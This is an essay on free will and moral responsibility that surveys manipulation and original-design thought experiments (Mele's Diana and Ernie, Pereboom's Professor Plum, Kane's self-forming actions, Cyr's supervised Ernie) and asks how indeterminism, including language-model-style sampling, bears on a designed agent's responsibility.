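# Designed agents whose acts are left to chance: indeterminism, responsibility and language-model sampling

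## The designed agent, and what changes when its acts are not determined

Philosophers often test theories of free will on imaginary agents whom somebody else has made or altered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions", and philosophers usually judge a theory of it by whether the agents it counts as free can be morally responsible, that is, deserve praise or blame. In some cases, scientists alter an adult, for instance by replacing a kind woman's values with a killer's while she sleeps. In others, the maker finishes before the agent exists. De Marco and Cyr (2024) call this second kind cases of original design in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a survey of this literature.

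In most stories about designed agents, the maker can determine exactly what the agent will do. Far fewer philosophers have asked what happens to responsibility if the maker leaves the act to chance, or determines only what sort of agent it will be. The same question arises for language models, programs that write text by choosing each piece at random according to probabilities they have computed. The easiest way to approach the question is through the best-known story of original design, in which nothing is left to chance.

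### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele tells this story in his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), and *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) quotes it at length. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, meaning one where the past and the laws of nature together allow exactly one future. She wants a certain event, E, to happen thirty years from now. She knows the state of the whole universe and all of its laws, so she can work out that if she combines some atoms in a particular way inside a woman named Mary, the resulting zygote (a fertilised egg cell) will grow into a man who thirty years later performs an act, A, that brings about E. She makes the zygote, and Mary's child, Ernie, does A at thirty.

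Mele describes Ernie so that he meets Mele's own list of conditions that would be enough for a free act according to compatibilism, the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. Ernie thinks the matter over rationally, judges that A is the best thing to do and does A because of that judgment. He is mentally healthy and practised in self-control, nobody has forced any relevant attitude on him, and he has the beliefs he needs to deliberate well. If he has values that he could not get rid of, they play no part in moving him to A.

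Other compatibilists set different conditions for responsibility. In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer (2011) requires that the agent act from a mechanism that is his own and that responds suitably to reasons. This responsiveness is roughly the ordinary capacity to see what counts for and against an act and to behave accordingly. For Harry Frankfurt, what matters is whether the agent identifies with the desires he acts on. Ernie can meet all of these conditions, since, as Fischer observes, the plausible ones seem to be compatible with one another. Kearns, following a change Mele made, also has Diana plan every act of Ernie's life and not only A, because a reader might otherwise excuse Ernie for A and hold him responsible for the rest.

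Mele (2013), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting*, defines compatibilism as the claim that there is at least one possible world in which determinism is true and somebody is morally responsible for something. Incompatibilism denies that any such world exists, so it implies that neither Ernie nor anyone else in his deterministic universe is responsible for anything. Libertarianism, in this debate, is incompatibilism plus the belief that free will exists. It therefore requires indeterminism, which means that at some moments more than one future is possible given the same past and the same laws. Libertarians believe there are free agents in a universe of this kind, but sceptics about responsibility doubt it.

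### The zygote argument

Mele uses the story to set out an argument for incompatibilism, which he calls the zygote argument. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does, because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from the origin of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
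3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

People's reaction to the story is the main support for premise 1. When Mele asks what else an incompatibilist could offer, he quotes Tomis Kapitan's comparison, in which Diana causes Ernie to behave in a certain way much as the designers of robots program their machines' responses to stimuli. If the robot is not to blame for what its programmers put into it, Ernie should not be either.

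Mele gives more of an argument for premise 2. He asks the reader to imagine another deterministic universe, almost the same as Ernie's, in which the identical zygote forms in Mary at the same moment in the normal way, without a goddess. Ernie's life there could match the original in every detail. He has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, the rest of the universe at that time or the laws of nature, so it is hard to see why he should be responsible in one and not in the other. But Mele points out that this reasoning alone is consistent with compatibilism, because a compatibilist can accept that the two cases are alike and say that Ernie is responsible in both.

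So the argument depends mainly on premise 1, and Mele is agnostic about that premise and therefore about the conclusion. He also thinks evidence for the premise is hard to collect, because an incompatibilist who judges Ernie unfree may only be reporting a belief about determinism that he held before hearing the story. Mele suggested testing the premise on reflective people who have not made up their minds.

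*The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* (Mickelson 2020) raises a further doubt, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises establish at most that there are no free agents wherever determinism is true. The conclusion adds that determinism is the reason there are none, but the correlation could have some other source. Mickelson first put this objection to Mele at a workshop in Budapest in 2012 and later published it in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015). By her account, Mele changed his conclusion after hearing her comments at the workshop, to one that makes no claim about explanation. The objection matters a good deal when an agent's acts are left to chance, because if determinism is not the reason Ernie lacks responsibility, removing determinism need not make him responsible.

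### Two ways for a compatibilist to reply

A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. In Michael McKenna's now-standard terms, the hard-line reply is to reject premise 1 and hold that Ernie is responsible. The soft-line reply is to reject premise 2 and look for a relevant difference between Ernie and ordinary determined people.

Fischer takes the hard-line position that Ernie can be responsible even if Diana designed him, and he argues for it by starting with an ordinary conception. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who in a deterministic universe grows up and does A at thirty while meeting every compatibilist condition. Fischer is inclined to call him responsible. He then changes the parents' state of mind by degrees. First they want a child, then they have detailed wishes about him, and finally they choose the moment of conception in the belief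 that it will ensure A. None of this seems to Fischer to affect what Ernie deserves thirty years later, and if the parents' intentions are irrelevant, then so are Diana's. In a second version, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic decides whether a robot with no aims implants the zygote in Mary, and everything after that is deterministic. Replacing the robot with Diana makes no difference that Fischer can find.

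Fischer does not claim to have proved compatibilism this way. Readers tend towards opposite verdicts depending on whether they begin with Diana or with John and Mary, and he calls the result a stalemate. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) returns to the argument and explains why it appeals to people although, in Fischer's view, compatibilists can meet it. Mele replied to the earlier paper that John and Mary merely believe they are ensuring A, whereas Diana has the power to ensure it intentionally. He asks readers to give John and Mary her knowledge as well and see whether they still feel the same about Ernie. That request is fair, and it shows how much of the story's appeal depends on what the designer knows.

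De Marco and Cyr distinguish two main types of soft-line reply. The first type says that manipulation bypasses the victim's own capacities for forming and revising values. This works fairly well for the woman whose values changed overnight, but not for Ernie, because Diana had finished before he had any capacities to bypass. The second says that the problem is the relation between the act and the manipulator, because Ernie is carrying out someone else's plan and ordinary people are not. A philosopher who takes this second view of Ernie has no obvious reason to change it on learning that the plan might have failed.

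### What Diana gets from determinism

Determinism has two roles in the story. It leaves Ernie with only one possible future, and it allows Diana to deduce what that future is. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, liken her to the intellect that Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows every force and position in nature and is uncertain of nothing. They add that to bring about A, Diana must also be able to work out what would follow from each of the other zygotes she might make, and then physically make the one that leads to A.

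They go on to argue that determinism does not guarantee any of this. Nothing travels faster than light, so when Diana assembles the zygote, she cannot have received any information about what is happening at that time many light years away, but some of that information will reach Ernie before he acts. In their example, a civilisation thirty light years away sends a message while Diana is at work. It arrives shortly before Ernie is due to find and steal a wallet, and he stays at home to watch the news. Even if the laws settled all of this in advance, Diana could not have foreseen it from where she was. Mele had already granted a different limit on what Diana can predict. On a Humean view, laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, including Ernie's act, so Diana cannot work out the laws from the complete past.

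Whether this defeats the zygote argument depends on what a thought experiment may stipulate. An incompatibilist can stipulate that Diana is outside the universe and has the knowledge she needs. Deery and Nahmias reply that the argument then concerns determinism together with an all-seeing creator, rather than determinism alone. For this report, the important point is that determinism is separate from a designer's ability to predict or influence an act. A determined act can be impossible for any designer to predict, and a designer can greatly influence an act that is not determined.

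### What a designer might fix instead

Suppose, then, that Diana cannot or does not settle that Ernie will do A. She might still fix every choice he will make and leave open only whether he remains able to make it. In a case Kearns describes, Diana builds Ernie so that every few seconds there is a small chance he becomes incapacitated. If this never happens, he performs all the acts she planned, and in fact it never happens. His acts are undetermined, since at each moment the past and the laws of nature also allow a future in which he collapses. But no future is open to him in which he considers the matter and chooses differently.

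Alternatively, she might fix the odds of each choice, building Ernie so that whenever he finds a lost wallet there is a 90 per cent chance that he keeps it and a 10 per cent chance that he hands it in. These are objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Ernie can now make either choice given the same past. Diana can rely more on the overall rate of theft than on any single choice. If she needs him to keep one particular wallet, she will probably get what she wants. If she needs him to keep ten in a row, and each choice is independent of the others, the chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Over a thousand wallets, she can count on about nine hundred thefts. She would have to know the odds, however, and Deery and Nahmias doubt that a designer limited by the speed of light could know them thirty years ahead, even in the simpler case where the only alternative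 to the planned act is a breakdown.

Diana might instead fix only Ernie's general dispositions and leave the results to circumstances. She might give him a generous nature and a short temper, for example, and take no further interest in him. Whether he ever hits anyone then depends on whom he meets and how he handles his temper. The closest published case is another of Kearns's variations, in which Diana builds an ideally rational Ernie but neither predicts nor plans what he will do. Kearns thinks that only a committed incompatibilist would call this Ernie unfree. His example is set in a deterministic world, so Ernie's acts are determined even though Diana's plan leaves them open, and a case of this type does not by itself show anything about indeterminism. Kapitan's robot is arguably another such case, since a programmer who fixes how a machine responds to stimuli has not fixed which stimuli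 it will meet.

### Three possible verdicts

If the original Ernie lacked responsibility only because he had a single possible future, then giving him more than one should make him responsible, or at least remove that obstacle. One would expect a libertarian to agree, although most would want to know what the alternatives are and how the choice between them comes about. If the added alternative is that Ernie falls unconscious, for example, it is not obvious that having it makes him any more responsible.

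Leaving Ernie's acts undetermined might also make no difference to his responsibility, and philosophers who disagree about whether he is responsible can agree on this. Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible even when his acts are determined, so indeterminism isn't needed to make him responsible. A philosopher who objects to Diana's plan will still see Ernie as her instrument when he carries it out, even if the plan could have failed.

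The remaining possibility is that indeterminism further undermines the agent's responsibility. According to the luck objection, if nothing settles which act an agent performs until he performs it, then which act he performs is a matter of luck and not under his control. A designed agent whose choices are undetermined would then be shaped by his maker's purposes and also subject to luck in what he chooses.

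These verdicts can come in degrees. Patrick Todd argues that an incompatibilist need only claim that Ernie is less blameworthy than he would otherwise be, and leaving an agent's acts undetermined could likewise raise or lower its responsibility. Few cases are available to test this. Philosophers have written several detailed stories about adults who are manipulated and then make undetermined choices, but De Marco and Cyr know of only one such detailed story about original design, in Cyr's *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2020).

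## An agent whose only alternative is to break down

The smallest change that makes a story like Ernie's indeterministic is to add a slight chance that he collapses before he acts. Mele made this change in 2005, in reply to an argument by the philosopher Derk Pereboom about a murderer called Professor Plum. Kearns later made the same change to Ernie's story.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom tells four versions of how Plum comes to kill White, and *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* sets out the first in full. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states at any time with a radio-like device. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will deterministically lead him to decide on murder. Without their intervention he would not have killed White. Yet Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions.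 He has no irresistible desire, he wants to have the desire he acts on, and he often reasons egoistically anyway.

Plum also responds to reasons. Pereboom supposes that the decision takes exactly 15 units of egoism and that the neuroscientists, who find the units expensive, induce no more than that. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken 16 units and he would have refrained. In his actual circumstances, however, 15 units guarantee the murder.

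In De Marco and Cyr's summary, the other three versions remove the manipulation in stages. In Case 2 the manipulators program Plum in advance, much as Diana designs Ernie. In Case 3 Plum grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him. In Case 4 he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulates him. Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he extends the verdict to Case 4. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility in all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision.

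Mele attacked that last step. In his version of the cases, which Cyr describes briefly, the manipulators press the button to make Plum decide to kill White, but there is a tiny chance that they incapacitate him instead. Suppose the murder goes ahead. The same past and the same laws also allowed a future in which Plum collapsed, so nothing determined his decision.

If Plum still seems not to be responsible, determinism cannot be the reason, because this version is not deterministic. The obvious candidate is the neuroscientists' interference, which also occurs in the original Case 1 and so could explain the verdict there too. An explanation that covers both versions is better than one that covers only the deterministic version, so Pereboom has not shown that determinism best explains why Plum isn't responsible.

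The inference depends on readers judging Plum the same way in both versions of the story. De Marco and Cyr think they do, because the change is so slight that it would be odd to excuse him in one version and blame him in the other. But a reader who blamed Plum from the start can blame him in both versions without inconsistency.

### How Pereboom can answer

Mele and Pereboom both later discussed whether the argument has to be an inference to the best explanation. When Pereboom restates it in his response to Fischer, he concludes that causal determination by factors beyond the agent's control is sufficient for a lack of responsibility. Mele's case is consistent with that claim, because determinism might be enough to remove responsibility even if Plum can also lack it in a world without determinism.

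That defends the conclusion against refutation but gives no reason to believe it. The reason was supposed to be that determinism best explains our verdict on Plum, and Mele has offered a rival explanation.

Pereboom has a better answer in his wider theory, which he presents in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues. He holds that responsibility depends on whether the agent is the source of the decision in the right way. If earlier states and events are the only causes of a decision, he thinks they threaten responsibility equally whether they guaranteed the decision or left it open. The agent might be responsible if he himself, as a whole and not just through events inside him, could cause decisions without being determined to do so. Philosophers call this agent causation. Pereboom thinks no one has shown it to be incoherent, but he doesn't find it credible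 given our best physical theories.

On this theory, Plum is not responsible in Mele's version because events he did not originate produced his decision, even though they might have made him break down instead. The same explanation covers all four of Pereboom's cases. Manipulation explains fewer of them, since nobody manipulates Plum in Case 4.

The wider explanation is an advantage only to someone who already agrees that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, which compatibilists don't. McKenna, arguing in the opposite direction, says that an open-minded person should start out undecided about Case 4 and, since Pereboom finds no relevant difference between the cases, should then be undecided about Case 1 too. The wider explanation also no longer mentions determinism, so it threatens the responsibility of ordinary people in an indeterministic world just as much, unless they are agent-causes. Pereboom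 accepts this result. Libertarians who think that free choices are caused by undetermined events can't accept it, so they can't answer Mele this way.

So I think Mele is right that determinism is not the best explanation of the verdict on Plum, but his case does not show that determined people are responsible.

### What the first premise of the zygote argument means

Kearns uses the chance of collapse to ask what the first premise of the zygote argument means. The premise says that Ernie is neither free nor responsible *because of* the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe. Many facts about the zygote clearly don't matter, such as its maker's name, Diana. Kearns thinks only three explanations are plausible: determinism, Diana's manipulation, or the two together. A defender of the argument can also decline to choose among them, so the premise has four readings. Kearns argues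 that the zygote argument fails on all of them.

If determinism is what makes Ernie unfree, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept the premise, and the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Diana also becomes unnecessary to the story.

Mele's wording fits the combined reading better, since it mentions both the making of the zygote and the deterministic universe. But Kearns points out that this reading conflicts with the conclusion. If Ernie is unfree only because manipulation and determinism work together, then a determined person whom nobody has manipulated differs significantly from him, and the second premise is false. If determinism alone is enough to make him unfree, then the combination does not explain why he is unfree, and the first premise is false.

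A defender might reply that determinism and manipulation are each enough on their own to make Ernie unfree. To support this without assuming incompatibilism, the defender has to show that manipulation would be enough in a world without determinism. The example of an Ernie who might collapse every few seconds but otherwise does everything Diana planned is meant to show this, because if he is unfree, determinism can't be the reason. Kearns thinks it far from obvious that this Ernie is unfree, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

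But the second premise then loses its support. Mele's comparison with a naturally conceived Ernie relies on both universes being deterministic, so that things outside each man's control settle everything he will ever do. If Ernie might collapse, such things don't settle everything he will do. So if Diana's manipulation still makes him unfree, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by making him her tool. An ordinary determined person is nobody's tool, so the verdict on Ernie gives no reason to think that person unfree.

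An incompatibilist could try to repair the comparison by keeping the risk of collapse and removing Diana. In the new case, the same zygote forms naturally in a universe with the same risk. The man who grows from it has no say over his zygote, the laws, or whether he collapses, and everything else he does follows from these. It would be strange if the tiny risk made him more responsible than a fully determined man. This connects the indeterministic case to ordinary determinism, but it cannot help someone who blames Ernie's lack of freedom on manipulation, because removing Diana may have solved that problem. The repair only works if Ernie is unfree because of something that all these men share.

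On the last reading, people find it intuitive that Ernie is unfree and leave the reason open. Kearns objects that the premise then has no defence beyond the intuition. He adds that if the intuition has nothing to do with manipulation, other determined Ernies should seem just as unfree, and he describes several who don't. In one story, Diana miscalculates and Ernie lives a life quite unlike the one she planned. In another, he discovers that she created him and carries out her plan out of gratitude. In a third, he discovers the plan and rebels. All three worlds are deterministic, but Kearns again expects only committed incompatibilists to call Ernie unfree. He infers that our reaction to Mele's original story depends largely on Diana's manipulation being secret and successful.

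Pereboom's account of why philosophers use manipulation stories suggests a reply. He thinks many people do not face up to what determinism implies, and that a manipulator helps them see it. If so, we should expect the rebellious Ernie to seem free, because the story draws attention to his defiance and away from the causes that made it inevitable. Kearns's examples show that manipulation affects people's judgments, but they can't show whether it misleads people or helps them notice something true. An incompatibilist still needs a reason to trust the reaction to Diana's success over the reaction to her failure, and the stories don't provide one.

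Kearns leaves open whether Ernie is responsible and argues that, if he isn't, nothing follows about whether ordinary determined people are. This is neither the hard line nor the soft line. Kadri Vihvelin, as De Marco and Cyr report, reaches a similar result by considering the idea that Ernie is Diana's tool. If being a tool justifies the verdict that he is not responsible, ordinary people differ from him in a way that matters. If it merely causes people to reach that verdict, the verdict is not evidence of anything.

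### The odds of collapse and the number of choices

Kearns says only that the chance of collapse is small and recurs every few seconds. Suppose it is one in a billion every five seconds. Thirty years contain about 189 million intervals of five seconds, and Ernie has to survive all of them to do A at thirty. If each interval is independent of the others, his chance is

(1 − 0.000000001)^189,000,000 ≈ 0.83,

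or about 83 per cent. Diana therefore has a 17 per cent chance of failing. If her plan covers eighty years, the chance that Ernie completes it falls to about 60 per cent. The risk in each interval has to be extremely small for the story to work at all: at one in a million, Ernie would last about two months on average.

Most of this uncertainty is about whether Ernie will live long enough to do A. If he reaches the last five seconds before it, the chance that he collapses is again only one in a billion. Throughout the thirty years, his only alternative to making the choice Diana planned is to collapse. When he finds a wallet that she has planned for him to keep, for example, he can keep it or collapse. The past and the laws of nature leave open whether he will make a choice, but they rule out a different one.

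The Ernie who finds wallets is 90 per cent likely to keep any one of them and otherwise hands it in. Diana can be more confident that he will keep a particular wallet than she can be, at the start, that the Ernie who might collapse will do A. But only the Ernie who finds wallets can choose differently. We therefore can't infer how many choices an agent has from the probability that its designer will succeed.

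Philosophers call an alternative robust if it could help explain why someone is responsible. In his chapter in the book by Fischer and colleagues, Pereboom proposes that the agent must have been able to will something else while correctly understanding that willing it would have spared her the responsibility she actually has. To show why this understanding matters, he describes a woman who is about to commit murder and has no reason to suspect that someone has put a drug in her coffee that would replace her murderous desire with love. She could have avoided the murder by taking a sip, but her ability to do so does not help explain why she is to blame for killing. Ernie's alternative is even weaker, because the woman could at least have decided to take a sip, while Ernie cannot will his collapse, which would just happen to him.

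There are also cases between a mere collapse and a robust alternative. De Marco and Cyr adapt one from Mele, in which manipulators replace the values of a kind woman, Paru, overnight. Until she decides, it is open whether she will choose to kill her neighbour Peter, choose to kill his twin, Pecker, or fall unconscious. Unlike Ernie, she has a second choice, which may even pass Pereboom's test, because choosing to kill Pecker would have spared her responsibility for killing Peter. But neither choice would keep her from being a murderer, so being able to choose otherwise does not always let an agent avoid blame.

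Incompatibilists who think responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise can say that Ernie isn't responsible whether or not he might collapse, because he has no other choice in either case. Kearns concedes that this lack of choice might explain his indeterministic case better than manipulation does. He replies that incompatibilists still need to argue that Ernie's origin removes the ability to do otherwise and that responsibility requires it. An incompatibilist who has those arguments no longer needs the story about Diana.

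Pereboom thinks a person can be responsible without a robust alternative. In his example, Joe is deciding whether to cheat on his taxes, and he could refrain only if he first paid more attention to moral reasons. Without Joe's knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if he did pay that much attention. He doesn't, the device stays idle, and he cheats on his own. Pereboom judges Joe responsible, so the lack of another choice cannot be what excuses Plum. For him the problem is the source of Plum's decision, which a chance of collapse doesn't change. Neal Tognazzini, in a passage that Cyr quotes, says that incompatibilists worry about an agent at the mercy of someone else, and would still worry if the manipulator made the act only 99 per cent probable. Cyr extends Kearns's case by giving Ernie real choices as well as a risk of destruction.

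A compatibilist who considers the original Ernie responsible has no reason to change his mind either, because the risk of collapse does not affect how Ernie deliberates when he stays conscious. The risk also creates little problem of luck. Ernie is lucky to reach thirty, but it is not a matter of luck that he chooses A rather than something else. Strokes put ordinary people in a similar position. A thief might have had a stroke just before he took a wallet, but nobody would blame him more or less because of that.

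## An agent that makes undetermined choices under its creator's supervision

A libertarian need not accept that Ernie has free will if his only alternative is to collapse. Robert Kane illustrates why in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*. He imagines a world where people set out to shoot prime ministers or press a button on a coffee machine, and usually succeed, but sometimes an undetermined event in a nerve makes them twitch and miss. These people have alternatives, and nothing determines what they do, but God has fixed in advance everything they want and try to do. Kane denies that they have free will, because they can do otherwise only by accident and can never will otherwise.

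He thinks a free agent must sometimes be able to choose either option voluntarily, on purpose and for reasons. If Diana gave Ernie such choices, it seems she would have to give up her control over him.

### How self-forming choices could free a designed agent

Kane calls what Diana does to the original Ernie covert non-constraining control. As De Marco and Cyr explain the term, Ernie does what he wants and intends to do, but Diana controls him so that he wants and intends only what she has planned. Nobody threatens or restrains him, so he notices nothing to object to.

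Kane rules this out with a condition he calls ultimate responsibility. An agent is ultimately responsible for an act only if he is responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of it. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he said that he could do no other. Suppose this was literally true, because his character and motives left him no choice. Kane thinks Luther could still be responsible, but only if he had helped to form that character through earlier choices. If those choices also came from a settled character, he would have to be responsible for that earlier character too, and so on without end, unless some of his choices had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls these undetermined choices self-forming actions, and the agent could willingly have chosen differently.

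The original Ernie fails this condition, because he is not responsible for the zygote or for anything else that made his acts inevitable.

Kane's main example of a self-forming action is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and call for help because it is right, but she also wants to go on for the sake of her career. Kane supposes that two connected networks of neurons carry out her efforts to make each choice. Her desire to help creates noise that hinders her effort to go on, and her desire to go on creates noise that hinders her effort to help. This noise leaves the result undetermined until one network reaches a threshold, and at that moment she has chosen. Kane compares this to solving a mathematical problem despite a distracting noise, where you are still the one who solved it even though the noise might have stopped you.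 The woman is working on two such problems at once, so whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Kane offers this as a theory of what the brain may be doing and doesn't claim that she is aware of making two efforts. He accepts that science might find no indeterminism of the right kind in the brain.

Kane admits that the noise reduces the businesswoman's control over each effort, but denies that it makes her less responsible. Suppose three assassins each kill a prime minister. Because of undetermined wavering of the arm, one had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and another had 80 per cent, while the third was certain to succeed. Kane thinks it would be absurd to call one less guilty than another. The comparison is of limited help with the businesswoman, since each assassin had already made up his mind and chance affected only whether he hit his target. Kane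 sees this, which is why he attributes a second effort to her. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough to answer the luck objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* counts luck as a problem for theories like Kane's and finds a similar one for agent-causal theories. In a doctoral dissertation, Fiorello (2025) builds on the idea of self-forming actions to undercut the objection.

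Kane says the businesswoman has plural voluntary control. She can bring about whichever option she wills, when she wills it and for her own reasons, without coercion and without any other agent controlling what she does or wills. Suppose Diana had built her. Diana could give her the conscience and the ambition, and could arrange for her to pass the alley, but couldn't settle which option she would choose. If Diana needed her at the meeting, Diana would have to wait to see whether she went. The choice would also shape the woman's character, so her later choices would come from a will she had partly formed herself.

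Russell (2010), in *Selective Hard Compatibilism*, states the libertarian's argument more generally, although he defends a form of compatibilism himself. Suppose a surgeon or a god implants in somebody a mechanism for responding to reasons. If the mechanism is deterministic, the implanter can pick one that will produce a certain decision in certain circumstances. If it is instead libertarian, the agent can decide differently in the same circumstances, an ability Russell calls exercise control. The implanter has then given her a power to choose but doesn't control how she uses it, so, the libertarian argues, it no longer matters where the power came from. If that is right, an agent with this power can be responsible for her choices even though somebody designed her.

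But this argument shows only that a creator cannot determine the choice. A creator could still make one choice more likely, arrange the situations in which the agent chooses, and dispose of an agent that chooses wrongly.

### Giving an adult new values and leaving the choice open

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2001 that manipulation is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists. In their story, which Cyr quotes, a neurologist kidnaps Jenny, a painter, and turns her into the psychological twin of a computer hacker. She wakes up with new values that she cannot help accepting as her own. After hearing on the news about a bank's new computing system, she moves a large sum into her own account. She seems not to be responsible for the theft, yet she apparently meets some libertarian conditions for responsibility.

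Libertarians can deny that Jenny is responsible by adding a condition about the agent's history, for instance that nobody else has forced her motives on her. Haji and Cuypers reply that compatibilists could protect themselves in the same way. Cyr disagrees, because even compatibilist theories with a condition about history, such as Fischer's, imply that Ernie is responsible. To raise the same problem for libertarians, a critic needs an example of a manipulated agent whose history also meets their condition.

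Matt King came closer in 2013 by adapting Kane's example. Beth is a businesswoman who has never been especially ambitious or gone out of her way to help people. Manipulators give her the competing values of Ann, who is driven by her career but also takes other people's needs seriously. When Beth witnesses a mugging, she feels the same conflict as Ann, and her choice is undetermined. King argues that if Beth is not responsible despite meeting incompatibilist conditions, and if she does not differ from ordinary people in an indeterministic world, then incompatibilism is false. He uses this argument to force a stalemate. An incompatibilist who relies on a bare intuition that manipulation removes responsibility should find the same intuition just as plausible when it counts against incompatibilism.

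Cyr, in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016), objects to several of King's steps. A sceptic such as Pereboom can agree that no libertarian conditions are enough for responsibility and remain an incompatibilist. Beth is as likely to help as to hurry on, so the manipulators have chosen her options but not her act. Cyr's main objection is that Beth doesn't meet Kane's conditions. Kane requires a modest kind of control over each of the two efforts, which he compares to an idea of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, a way of making decisions is an agent's own only if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame, and she must have reached this view on appropriate evidence. Beth doesn't know what the manipulators have done, so she has not taken responsibility for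 her new motives.

Cyr repairs the case by giving her the chance to do so. In his version, Beth is a philosophy professor whose dean wants her to be as industrious as Ann. The manipulators find out how Ann made herself the person she is and implant the same ways of making decisions in Beth. If Beth ever acts differently from Ann, they will incapacitate her. As it turns out, she follows Ann's path and takes responsibility for the person she becomes, and when she sees a mugging she hurries on to her committee work. To meet the requirement about evidence, Cyr has her believe that getting these ways of making decisions from other people is no different from getting them from blind nature. He doesn't think anyone should believe this, so a defender of Kane might question whether Beth's evidence is appropriate.

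Even this version doesn't establish King's conclusion. Factors beyond their control determine what manipulated people do and what ordinary people in a deterministic world do, and this similarity plausibly matters. Cyr finds no comparable similarity between his Beth and ordinary people in an indeterministic world. Such people can come to reflect on the values they started with, perhaps decades later, and those values don't make the result of this reflection likely. The case therefore shows at most that Kane's conditions are not sufficient.

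The indeterministic variants in Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) are also about adults, and one of them is the model for Paru. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, consider such variants about as problematic as the deterministic originals. But a libertarian who cares about history can exclude Paru for the same reason as Jenny, since somebody overwrote the person she used to be. That reason doesn't apply to Ernie, who had no earlier self to overwrite.

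### Cyr's supervised Ernie

Cyr's 2020 case therefore returns to original design. Diana is now a goddess in an indeterministic world. She knows its laws and understands human genetics very well. She builds Ernie's zygote because she wants him to live a particular life that leads up to his doing A at thirty. She can deduce that, before he makes any morally significant decision, he will have a psychological profile, which Cyr calls P, that includes all the beliefs, desires and values she wants him to have. P doesn't determine what he does afterwards, but it makes a life that follows her plan possible, and more likely than if he had some other profile.

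Diana also supervises Ernie, often secretly putting him in circumstances that her plan requires and that he would otherwise have avoided. Cyr takes this idea from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly lives out somebody else's plan. Diana once makes Ernie ill just before a party where he would have met the love of his life, because meeting her would have made A unthinkable for him. She will obliterate him at once if he ever departs from the plan, but he never does.

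Unlike the Ernie who might collapse, this one has real alternatives. At various points he has to choose between what morality requires and what he thinks is best for himself, and he can choose either. If he chose against Diana's plan, she would destroy him, but he would still have made the choice. These choices influence the character traits that eventually lead him to do A.

Cyr doesn't specify the odds of Ernie's choices, but they affect how much control Diana has. Suppose P makes Ernie 90 per cent likely to choose as planned each time, and the plan depends on twenty independent choices. The chance that he makes all of them as planned is about 12 per cent. If the choices are evenly balanced, as they were for King's Beth, the chance is less than one in a million. The chance would be lower still if Campbell (2017), in *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism*, is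 right that Kane's framework implies that all choices are undetermined, including those that come from a settled character. Diana also gets only one attempt, unlike the scientist in one of Roger Clarke's cases, who makes a shopper choose again until she picks the eggs he prefers. The threat to obliterate Ernie doesn't make him more likely to do A, but only ensures that he has done it if he is still alive after thirty.

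### Three libertarian theories and one argument

Libertarians disagree about what a free choice is like, so Cyr wrote the story to satisfy as many of them as he could. He checks it against one theory of each main type. Kane's theory is event-causal, meaning that events such as an agent's having certain reasons cause his choice without determining it. Ernie makes self-forming choices between morality and self-interest. Cyr also thinks Ernie clearly has the modest control over each effort that Kane requires.

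In Timothy O'Connor's agent-causal theory, a free act begins when the agent himself causes an intention. The agent's reasons can't cause that intention, because then an event would cause it. O'Connor therefore includes the reason in the intention's content, so that the agent intends to do A in order to satisfy reason R. Cyr stipulates that Ernie regularly causes his own intentions and that his intention to do A has this content.

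On Carl Ginet's non-causal theory, a decision is a mental act without a cause, and it has an "actish" quality, meaning that the agent seems to bring it about directly. Apart from that, Ginet requires that nothing causally determine the decision, that the agent be rational and that he not be under an irresistible compulsion. Ernie qualifies, since Diana never tampers with his brain while he decides. One might doubt that the same man can satisfy both O'Connor and Ginet. Cyr answers that Ernie can cause the act A although his decision to do A is uncaused. If that answer fails, he could tell the story separately for each theory, because his argument takes them one at a time:

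1. Intuitively, Ernie is neither free nor responsible for doing A.
2. According to [a particular libertarian theory], Ernie is free and responsible for doing A.
3. So that theory is false.

The zygote argument also has a premise that compares Ernie with ordinary people. Cyr leaves out such a premise because Ernie's circumstances are too peculiar to support a general conclusion about people in indeterministic worlds. He tests only whether a theory's conditions are enough for freedom.

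Cyr doesn't share the intuition in the first premise, and this Ernie doesn't seem unfree to him. He addresses his argument to people who judge the original Ernie unfree, and asks what basis they could have for judging the supervised Ernie differently. If they have none, manipulation is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists. He concludes that manipulation arguments divide believers in free will from sceptics, rather than compatibilists from incompatibilists.

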